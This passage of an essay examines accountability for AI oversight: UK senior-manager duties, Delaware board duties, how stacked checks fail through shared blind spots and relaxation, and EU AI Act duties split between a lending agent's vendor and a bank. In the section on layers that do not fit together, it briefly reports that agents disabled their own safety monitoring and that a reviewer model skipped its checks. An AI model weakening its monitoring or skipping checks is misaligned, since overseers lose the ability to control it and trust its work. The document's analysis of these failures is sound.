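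AI makes those questions harder to answer. TSB moved to its platform on a single weekend, so there was a specific claim of readiness to examine. An AI supplier may update a model every few weeks, while customers and fraudsters also change their behaviour. Mills notes that a one-off check of a model often fails to deal with these changes, and that firms remain accountable even where the model's behaviour is partly outside their control. The manager therefore has to obtain assurance repeatedly, from people who may not fully understand the model either.

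The low number of fines is consistent with two opposite explanations. Managers may have taken the regime seriously, leaving few breaches to punish, or cases may have been too difficult to prove, and managers gradually learned that the threat was weak. We can't tell which is right from the number of penalties alone. The regime has produced very little public reasoning about how an executive should supervise an automated system, and none of the cases described here involved AI.

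The objection that naming one person creates a scapegoat deserves more care than it usually gets. A head of operations who answers for an AI system that another department chose, and that a vendor can alter, partly resembles the operator in Elish's moral crumple zone. The legal test offers some protection because it requires only what was reasonable in that person's position. But if the manager could not have prevented the breach, the test clears them and may leave nobody accountable. A stricter test would hold the manager responsible, but unjustly.

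Executives largely escape this dilemma because they can refuse a system, whereas operators have to work with the one they inherit. A senior manager who cannot find out how a system behaves can delay it, restrict it to payments under $500 or turn it down, and doing so would itself be a reasonable step. The excuse that nobody could have supervised the system is therefore weak from the person who approved it, and stronger from a manager who inherited responsibility without that choice. A Statement of Responsibilities that names someone with no power to stop the system identifies the wrong person to the regulator.

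The complaint about paperwork seems to me the hardest to dismiss, because it follows from the test itself. A manager who expects to have to prove that they took reasonable steps will want a record of every one, and it is easier to produce a record than to ask a good question. The finance director could commission a monthly review, file it unread, and look better prepared than a colleague who phoned the analyst and wrote nothing down. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms to the regime aimed at halving the burden on firms. Managers who don't know what is enough will also tend to document everything, or avoid useful systems altogether. Respondents told Mills that clearer guidance on reasonable steps would make them more confident about adopting autonomous AI.

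A regulator can make empty records less useful by asking what the manager did with them. If a monthly review showed that one in five new suppliers was fake, the regulator would mainly want to know whether anyone changed the threshold. Separate risk and audit teams inside the firm can ask the same question.

### Directors' duties in Delaware

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires much less of directors and senior officers. Its courts held in the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to the board. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) confirmed that directors are liable only if they completely failed to set up such a system, or had one and consciously failed to monitor it. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a court extended similar duties to senior officers. Shareholders usually bring these claims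 on the company's behalf, and they have to show bad faith, which is far harder than showing that a manager's steps were unreasonable.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders proceed with a claim that the board of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had failed to oversee food safety. The company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular process for hearing about food safety, and no record in its minutes of discussing the reports. The court considered food safety too central to a company with one product for the board to leave it entirely to management.

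Blue Bell's directors allegedly had no system for learning about the danger, whereas the payment firm's finance director has a dashboard that counts disputed payments but misses fraudulent ones. In Delaware he would probably not be liable, because a badly designed dashboard is not evidence of bad faith. A British regulator could still ask him why he never found out what the dashboard was measuring.

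## How several layers of oversight can each rely on the others

After the twelve frauds, the payment firm's finance director might buy a second automated check from another vendor and run it on every payment that the first check releases. Most security advice would support him, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The second check's value depends on whether it catches the frauds that the first one misses, and on whether the people in charge of the first check keep it as strict as before.

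### What a second check adds

Suppose 1,000 fraudulent drafts reach the firm over several years and the first check misses 10% of them. With no other check, the firm pays 100 of the drafts. If the second check also misses 10%, and its misses are independent of the first's, it stops 90 of those 100 and the firm pays ten.

Now suppose the analyst raises her threshold from 40 to 50, because the operator's queue is long and she expects the second check to catch whatever slips past. Her check now misses 20% of frauds. The second vendor knows that its product is a backup, so it tunes it to raise fewer false alarms, and that check, on its own, misses 20% too. Because both vendors trained their models on similar past frauds, the second check misses 60% of the frauds that got past the first, and the firm pays 120 fraudsters, more than it did with one check.

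| Arrangement | Frauds that pass the first check | Share of those that the second check misses | Frauds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 100 | n/a | 100 |
| Two independent checks | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Both relax, but stay independent | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Neither relaxes, but they share blind spots | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Both relax and share blind spots | 200 | 60% | 120 |

With these numbers, neither relaxation nor shared blind spots alone would make two checks worse than one. A second check that catches nothing lets through no more errors than the first did alone, so the total can rise only if somebody relaxes the first check. In built-in oversight, that usually means a designer changed a setting, so investigators can look for that decision after a failure.

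It may still be hard to say who should answer for the 120. The vendor can truthfully say that its product catches 80% of frauds, because it does when tested on all 1,000. The analyst can say the same of her check, and the finance director can say that he doubled the number of checks. None of them measured the 60%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring this kind of figure directly, as the rate at which a checker accepts the worker's actual errors, because a checker with good overall accuracy can still accept a large share of them.

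Even a rare shared cause of failure can make the chance that two checks both fail much higher than multiplying their miss rates suggests. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance that one event disables both barriers from the chance that each fails by itself. If a data outage disables both of the firm's checks 2% of the time, and each otherwise independently misses 10% of frauds, the chance that a fraud passes both is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 3%. That is about three times the 1% expected from independent checks, and the outage accounts for about two-thirds of it.

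The more layers there are, the more it matters whether they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of the safeguards add nothing. Dung and Mai also compared seven AI safety techniques against seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no measured failure rates.

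### Sagan's argument about guards

The best-known case against simply adding layers concerns people with guns. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could increase the risks it was meant to reduce, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode errors.** One fault defeats every layer at once. Each extra guard is another person who might secretly work for the attackers, and one insider can undo the work of the rest.
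- **Social shirking.** People do less because they believe that others will do the job.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take greater risks.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, gives examples. The DC-10 airliner had three redundant hydraulic lines, but an accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held them all. More than 100 people took part in reviews of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspected that nobody noticed partly because there were so many reviewers. That is plausible, but the crash alone cannot show that ten reviewers would have done better. At the payment firm, the analyst's new threshold is overcompensation, and cutting the operator's hours because the firm now has two checks would be too.

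*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepts that guards affect each other's performance but objects that Sagan's results depend on invented numbers. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead had each additional guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by either 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the results of all three rules, assuming that one effective guard is enough to stop an attack.

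| Guards | Sagan's rule (minus 15 points) | Minus 15% of current level | Minus 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's rule, even a third guard does slight harm, while under the mildest rule more guards keep helping. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which rule was right, and that extra guards could also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight, and would have enough people to make sure that nobody did a critical job alone.

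Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation. Common-mode errors made the simulated security worse as the guard force grew, and shirking wasted effort and aggravated those errors. Overcompensation alone did not make adding guards reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to a common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's reasoning is internally consistent, but it is built on his assumptions, so experiments are needed to measure how much people actually relax.

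### People who check after a machine

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students in Berlin to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. In the team condition, a robot appeared to inspect each board first and marked the defects it found. The other participants worked alone and saw no marks. Everyone saw the same 320 pictures, which were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record where each person looked and for how long.

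The robot's marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter it missed five defects. On average, people working alone found 4.2 of those five (missing about 15%), while people working after the robot found 3.3 (missing about 34%).

Both groups uncovered around 90% of each picture, spent about the same time on it, and reported trying hard. Cymek and colleagues think the people who checked after the robot were looking without really processing what they saw. If so, an employer could not detect the problem by recording how long a reviewer spends on each case, and the reviewer might honestly deny having relaxed.

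The result is tentative because it rests on five defects and a small group of students in a laboratory, and the robot's inspections were simulated. The researchers had expected to find less searching but did not, and they proposed their explanation based on attention only after seeing the results. They called for a larger replication.

The second layer did not backfire either. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people left its correct marks in place, the pair found about 98% of all defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone. The pair did this well even though reliance on the robot roughly doubled the number of defects that escaped both layers. In the payment example, the total rose above 100 because the first check became less careful, which could not happen with the robot.

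Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether first inspectors relax when they know that someone will check after them. Participants searched noisy images for a rare letter, a task modelled on reading mammograms. In one of her two experiments, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector. First inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image, second inspectors spent 7.0, and people working alone spent 7.6. The first inspectors therefore did not slack off, and may have worked harder because someone would see their marks. In the block where the supposed colleague missed everything, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%.

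In her other experiment, the second inspector could not see the first inspector's marks. Neither inspector relaxed, and pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. Cymek also reviews two aviation studies in which pairs who monitored an autopilot together detected no more of its failures than individuals did. In another study she reviews, set in a simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation so much less when they had a partner that the pair's combined checking did not differ significantly from one person's. Two people watching the same automation at the same time may therefore add less than two people who inspect in turn.

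Field evidence on reviewers of AI work is closer to the laboratory finding about second inspectors. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of AI agents' code over 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer comments on individual lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers may partly have learned that the agents' code was usually fine, just as the people behind the robot learned to expect no defects.

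### AI checkers with the same blind spots

An automated check can make the same mistakes as the check before it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this problem in programs written by people in 1986, when they tested a method of writing the same program several times and taking a majority vote of the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 27 programmers from two universities worked from one specification without communicating. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because similarly trained people tend to misread the same difficult passages.

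According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus have since repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failures. Using different models made shared failures less common, but the programs' failures were still far from independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of AI judges overlap. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and were scored against the majority answer of 100 people. A panel of *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ* is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items,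 which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Kohli used models from 2024 and 2025 on a task where people often disagree, so newer models on clearer tasks may differ more. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that three recent models from different companies shared on average only 16% of their errors when checking research work and 21% when checking coding work. One was too strict, while the others overlooked missing steps. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and paying for the vendors' better models did not remove the correlation. The finance director cannot assume that the second vendor's product will miss different frauds just because another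 company sells it, so somebody has to compare which frauds each product misses.

### When the layers do not fit together

Shared blind spots and relaxed standards weaken the checks themselves. Layers can also fail because they are poorly coordinated, even if each check works well on its own.

Suppose the payment firm gives an AI agent permission to tidy its supplier records. The IT team checks that only approved users edit the records, and the analyst's software checks that each draft matches the records. The agent receives a fraudulent email and replaces a supplier's bank account with the fraudster's. The IT team sees an approved user making a permitted edit, and the next draft matches the altered record. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the supplier requested the change. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado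 Romero, 2026) lists this as a distinct type of failure, in which valid permissions combine into a chain of actions that nobody authorised.

People often close such gaps informally. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) describes the "invisible compensatory labor" of operators who sort out ambiguities left by an unclear division of work. The clerk who used to approve every payment might have phoned the supplier because the new account looked odd, although her job description never mentioned such calls. When the firm automates her job, it can lose that safeguard without noticing.

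It can also be unclear who has authority over the safeguards. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October report that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

A change to one layer of oversight can break an assumption that another layer relies on. Leveson's later book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever controls a process, whether a person or a program, relies on a model of how that process behaves. If the process changes and the model does not, an accident can follow even though no component has broken. Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe fits this account because it relied on an attentive operator after the company had removed the second person from the car.

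In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) deliberately produced a failure of this kind. One AI model reviewed short financial briefs drafted by another, and could look up any of a brief's nine figures in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error, and Lijo planted errors in 30% of them.

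When the instructions gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. The reviewer caught every error on the lines it looked up, but given a 3% error rate, skipping the check was the better choice. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, because in most reviews the reviewer repeated that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

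One researcher ran this small test on one reviewing model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems, but the mechanism is easy to recognise. If the payment firm switches to a cheaper drafting model and nobody updates the error rate in the checker's instructions, the check will stop being useful with no obvious sign. The person to question is whoever should have passed on the change.

A system can do harm even when each of its parts complies. The main example in a paper by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, written at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, is a group of AI agents that approve loans. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. People with short credit histories are harder to assess, so they lose more points than equally creditworthy applicants with longer histories.

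If two applicants both deserve a score of 0.50, the paper's starting level of caution (0.3) and its levels of uncertainty for their groups (0.30 and 0.65) lower their scores to 0.41 and about 0.31. With a pass mark of 0.35, the agent approves the first and rejects the second. The control on each agent checks only that applicants with the same final score get the same decision, and every agent always passes that check.

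The researchers simulated 200 such agents that became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41, though no agent violated the local check. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted the most cautious agents, the gap stayed at about 0.05. They built the growing caution into the model and let the monitor measure the gap without error, so neither result predicts what would happen at a bank. The simulation does show that the overall result can be discriminatory even when every agent passes its local check.

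After such a result, each agent's owner could produce a clean record, because the unfairness exists only in the agents' combined results. A firm that assigns an owner to every agent may still have no one responsible for those combined results.

### When layering works

Layers of oversight add the most protection when they fail for different reasons. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that measure different things, use different technology or draw on different power supplies. At the payment firm, phoning a supplier on the number in its original contract adds more than having a second model read the same invoice, because a fraudulent invoice cannot alter that number. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a result in which a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% for the same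 level of safety.

Each check also needs its own owner, who may not relax it in reliance on another check unless the owner of that check agrees. The analyst would then have had to tell the second check's owner that she was raising her threshold, and the owner could have replied that the second check missed the same frauds. But separate owners can leave gaps between their responsibilities, so one more person has to be accountable for the combined result (the three lines model, which divides duties among business, risk and audit staff, is one way to arrange this). That person would monitor the bank's overall approval gap, or count the frauds that pass both checks.

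Finally, the organisation has to test the handover from one layer to the next. Bunn wanted nuclear facilities to learn from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and wanted people outside the guard force to design them, because guards were unlikely to take their own shirking seriously. The payment firm could similarly collect frauds that the first check is known to miss and feed them to the second, which would have revealed the 60%. The planted errors that test an operator's attention can also test the handover, if they reach him as alerts from the second check and someone records whether he stops the payments in time. Shirking was hard to measure among Bunn's guards because they always knew when an exercise was under way, but the firm need not tell the operator which of his drafts are fake.

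## When provider and deployer each hold part of the oversight

Before raising her threshold, the payment firm's analyst could ask the vendor of the second check whether its product misses the same frauds as her own check. But she has no authority over that vendor, which may not know the answer or want to share it. Many organisations that buy AI systems have this problem, because part of the oversight comes with the product and stays under another company's control.

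A commercial AI agent often depends on three companies. One trains the language model and decides what it should refuse to do. Another builds a product on the model and supplies the checks and default settings. The third, the customer, sets its own limits and employs the people who handle exceptions. Cobbe, Veale and Singh argue in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023) that the outcome depends on how these organisations work together, so examining one of them may not explain a harm. They call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A company may know its own suppliers and customers well but have little idea who is beyond them.

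People inside these companies may also define their responsibility narrowly. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power or their job, and belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain. This was reasonable in part because programmers build software in modules so that nobody has to understand the whole. An engineer who improves a general tool for reading documents can't know that a bank will use it to refuse loans. But the bank's engineers can also disclaim responsibility, on the grounds that they didn't build the tool.

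One proposed remedy is to make each layer accountable for its own contribution. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) suggests that suppliers pass test results and safety guarantees down the chain, that customers rely on them by contract, and that independent auditors check them at several points. Financial auditing works similarly. This should help with a defect that stays inside one layer.

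Documentation helps less when the harm comes from how systems interact. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where one vendor's system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's system uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now indicates a slightly different level of risk, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Both vendors could document their own products accurately, and neither set of documents would reveal the problem.

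### A bank and its lending agent

Suppose a bank buys an AI agent to handle personal loan applications. The vendor built the agent on another company's language model. The agent reads an applicant's bank statements, asks for missing documents and estimates the chance that the applicant will default. The vendor set it to approve applicants whose estimated risk is below 4%, refuse those above 15% and send the rest to a credit officer. The bank can change both thresholds on a settings page.

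The vendor's tests showed that the agent overestimates the risk for self-employed people by about four percentage points, because their income arrives irregularly. The vendor considered this acceptable, since most of these applicants would still score between 4% and 15% and a credit officer would read their statements. A year later, the bank's credit officers have a backlog, so the head of lending lowers the refusal cut-off to 10%. A self-employed translator with a true risk of 8% applies, and the agent puts her risk at 12%. The agent refuses her application by itself, although a credit officer would have seen it under the old cut-off.

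| Party | What it sets | What it can inspect | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's general behaviour | Its own tests of the model | That this bank uses the model for lending |
| Vendor | How the agent estimates risk, the default cut-offs and the range of settings available | Test results for different groups of applicants | That the bank has lowered the cut-off |
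| Bank | The cut-offs in use and the number of credit officers | Its applications, scores and refusals | That the agent overestimates the risk of self-employed people |

The bank is unlikely to notice the mistake from its own results. The translator never gets a loan, so she can't show that she would have repaid it. The bank's default rate may fall and the backlog will shrink, which makes the new cut-off look like a success. The bank could find the error without the vendor's help by sending a random sample of refused applicants to a credit officer, but it would first need a reason to check.

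The translator was refused because an error the vendor knew about combined with a cut-off the bank knew about. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to divide duties between companies in this position.

### What the AI Act asks of each company

The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example. A system that only detects financial fraud, like the payment firm's, is not in the credit-scoring category. The lending agent would still be high-risk even if every case went to a credit officer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification.

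Article 14 requires the provider, here the vendor, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider may build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The vendor did both, building in the range of scores that go to a credit officer and relying on the bank to have an officer read the statements.

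Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed creates a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law. The vendor and the bank must each keep the automatic logs they control, normally for at least six months.

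Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The vendor can therefore design a safeguard that depends on credit officers, while the bank decides how many applications those officers see. The vendor is supposed to explain in the instructions how the bank's decision affects the safeguard. If it warned the bank not to set the cut-off below 12% without testing the effect on self-employed applicants, the head of lending ignored the warning and the bank bears much of the responsibility. If it gave only the agent's average accuracy, much of the responsibility falls on the vendor, because it withheld the fact that made the cut-off dangerous.

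Article 17 requires the vendor to have a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as testing, data, risk and incident reporting. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Unlike the UK rules for senior managers, Article 17 doesn't require a regulator to approve a named individual for each area. But an investigator could still ask the vendor which post was responsible for deciding that a four-point error was acceptable.

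The Act requires less of this from the bank. Article 26 requires a deployer to assign people to oversee the system, but does not expressly require it to record who may change the limits. Article 27 goes a little further for credit scoring. Before first using the agent, the bank must assess the agent's effects on people's rights and describe its human oversight and its internal arrangements for when something goes wrong. A careful bank would name the owner of the cut-off in this assessment, but a bank could probably complete it without doing so, even though the cut-off determines which applicants a person ever sees.

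The model developer also has duties, mostly concerning larger-scale risks. Under a voluntary EU code, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models assign four responsibilities internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These roles concern "systemic" risks, meaning very large-scale harms, so they would not normally cover an error in one bank's loan decisions.

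None of the high-risk duties applies to the lending agent yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, published that July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, which include credit scoring and recruitment.
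- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The standard on quality management came out in October 2026, while the others for high-risk systems were still in development. Some older systems may stay exempt from the duties for longer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act covers most systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly.

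### When a change of settings makes the bank a provider

The bank starts out as a deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes a provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The bank would then take over the provider's duties, including a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate with the bank.

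A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The lending agent's purpose has not changed, but it is much harder to say whether the lower cut-off affects its compliance. Schnurr discusses a close parallel, in which a human-resources department uses the vendor's settings page to change how a system weighs job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risks may change even though nobody has altered any code or training data, and he leaves open whether this counts as substantial. He also includes changes to safety thresholds and to human oversight among those that can alter a system's risks, and the head of lending arguably changed both by lowering the cut-off.

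Who counts as the provider depends partly on what the vendor assessed. If it assessed the agent with refusal cut-offs anywhere from 5% to 20%, it foresaw a setting of 10% and remains the provider. If it assessed only 12% to 18%, the bank may have become the provider without noticing. Schnurr points out that vendors can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment. A broad assessment costs more and makes the vendor responsible for more settings, while a narrow one leaves customers to reassess the system whenever they go outside it. A vendor that assessed nothing below 12% but lets customers select 10% should have to explain why it offers that setting.

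Making the bank the provider would put the duties on the company that changed the limit, but the bank would then have to assess a system whose test results belong to the vendor. The Act requires the vendor to share the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, but it does not specify how much that includes or how trade secrets affect it. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require the bank to tell the vendor about the modification, and it is unclear whether vendors have to watch for changes their customers make. The vendor could therefore owe the bank this help without knowing that the bank had modified the system.

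A bank could also lower its cut-off by one point every two months. Each step might be too small to count as a substantial modification, although the total would not be. Schnurr suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to one. But he warns against reading the term too broadly, because companies might then stop improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. If the bank found the translator's problem and wanted to correct the scores of self-employed applicants, that correction might be a substantial modification too. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow reading, but this worry seems well founded.

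The law is clearer if the bank builds more of the system itself. If it turned a general-purpose assistant into a tool for ranking loan applicants, it would become the provider because it had given the assistant a high-risk purpose. The assistant's supplier might also have obligations. Under the draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid them if the supplier's marketing promotes those uses. Article 25 is harder to apply to an agent that starts doing such work without being told to, for example by sorting applicants while organizing an inbox, because the article is written for cases in which somebody changed the purpose.

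In May 2026 the European Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with examples of when each trigger applies. Such guidelines help companies plan, but they are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who should set the limits

This uncertainty matters for anticipatory oversight because someone has to set and revise the limits. Baum and colleagues assume this is the deployer's job, although Article 14, the Act's main article on human oversight, is addressed to providers. They reconcile the two by treating limit-setting as one of the deployer's duties under Article 26, and reading Article 14 as requiring providers to supply a system whose limits a deployer can set, inspect and revise. They leave open whether providers also share this job through the default limits and escalation triggers they ship.

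They also leave open whether setting the limits could itself be a substantial modification. If it could, a bank that revised its cut-offs every month based on what it found would risk becoming a provider, while one that kept the vendor's defaults would not. The Act would then discourage the revisions that make anticipatory oversight more than a formality. The guidelines on Article 25 could avoid this by treating revisions within a range the provider has tested as ordinary use.

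The lending case suggests dividing oversight by what each company knows. The bank should choose the cut-off because it knows its customers, its staffing and how many bad loans it can afford. The vendor knows where the agent's estimates are unreliable, so it should set the range within which a cut-off is safe and explain what happens outside it. In practice, many of the vendor's customers will probably keep the default cut-off, which the vendor chose. But a bank that accepts 15% without asking where it came from has still decided to use it on its own applicants.

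Even when the bank and the vendor divide the work of oversight, each can owe a full account of the same harm, according to Baum and colleagues, who reject the idea that more responsibility for one party leaves less for the others. The translator could ask the bank why it stopped sending applicants like her to a credit officer without checking the effect, and ask the vendor why the settings page gave no warning. How to order these demands when several parties are fully answerable remains a question of governance. Having several answerable parties is better than having none, though it may not feel that way to an applicant whom each company refers to the other.

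### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a dispute over whether a credit agency or a lender was responsible for a decision to refuse a loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will pay their debts and sells them to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it gave only a general outline of its method, withheld the weighting as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

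EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. Where it allows them, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court reasoned that people would otherwise be left with a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had only prepared a decision, and the lender could not explain a score that it had not calculated.

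Under the ruling, whoever in effect settles the outcome makes the decision, even if someone else signs the letter. This reasoning suits built-in oversight, but it doesn't mean that the lending agent's vendor decided the translator's application. SCHUFA calculated the score itself from data it held, whereas the bank runs the agent on its own customers and chose the 10% cut-off. The refusal of her application is therefore much more clearly the bank's own automated decision. The ruling also concerns a person's rights against automated decisions, so it doesn't establish who was at fault or who must pay.

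The bank might respond by having a credit officer officially decide every proposed refusal. That would protect the translator only if the officer really reconsidered the score. If he confirmed nearly all of them, a court could still find that the bank drew strongly on the agent, while the file would name him as the employee who had approved each refusal.

Jake Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), argues that oversight law helps create such arrangements inside organisations. He distinguishes legal regimes that treat the human as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as an input to a supply chain. Each gives the overseer a different relationship to the organisation that controls the automation. Managers can therefore use oversight requirements to balance compliance against efficiency and to influence who is held accountable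 and liable. In the bank's case, the credit officer would be the final decision-maker on paper, but the head of lending would still control the cut-off, the workload and the time per file.

This would explain why lawmakers and companies keep relying on human oversight despite its poor record at catching errors. Goldenfein writes that studies consistently find it does not improve performance. That claim is too strong for such mixed evidence, but his argument does not depend on it. His argument also does not require anyone at the bank to set out to create a scapegoat, because a manager who only wants to comply with the law and clear the backlog could produce the same arrangement.

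### What a contract can move

The vendor's contract with the bank might exclude liability for any setting the bank chooses and cap all other claims at a year's fees. If the bank agreed, it would still have its duties under the AI Act, because it owes them to the public and the authorities that enforce them are not parties to the contract. For most breaches of a provider's or deployer's duties, the maximum fine for a large company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

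Article 25 expressly lets the parties allocate responsibilities differently by contract in only one of its three situations, where a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system. It has no such clause for substantial modifications or changes of purpose. On that wording, if the lower cut-off was a substantial modification, the bank and the vendor could not agree by contract that the vendor was still the provider.

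Compensation law makes a similar distinction between what companies owe each other and what they owe the person harmed. If two companies are responsible for damage from unlawful data processing, the victim can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. New EU product-liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, stop companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. But those rules cover harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not a refused loan. The translator may have no claim for compensation at all, because a lender that overestimates someone's risk has not necessarily broken the law.

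Shifting liability by contract can be sensible. If the vendor agreed to cover losses from errors it knew about and did not disclose, it would have a good reason to disclose them. But these terms depend on bargaining power, so a small bank may accept liability for faults that only a large vendor could find. A duty that companies cannot sign away prevents this, though it can also fall on a company that lacks the means to fulfil it. This would happen if the bank became a provider without access to the vendor's tests.

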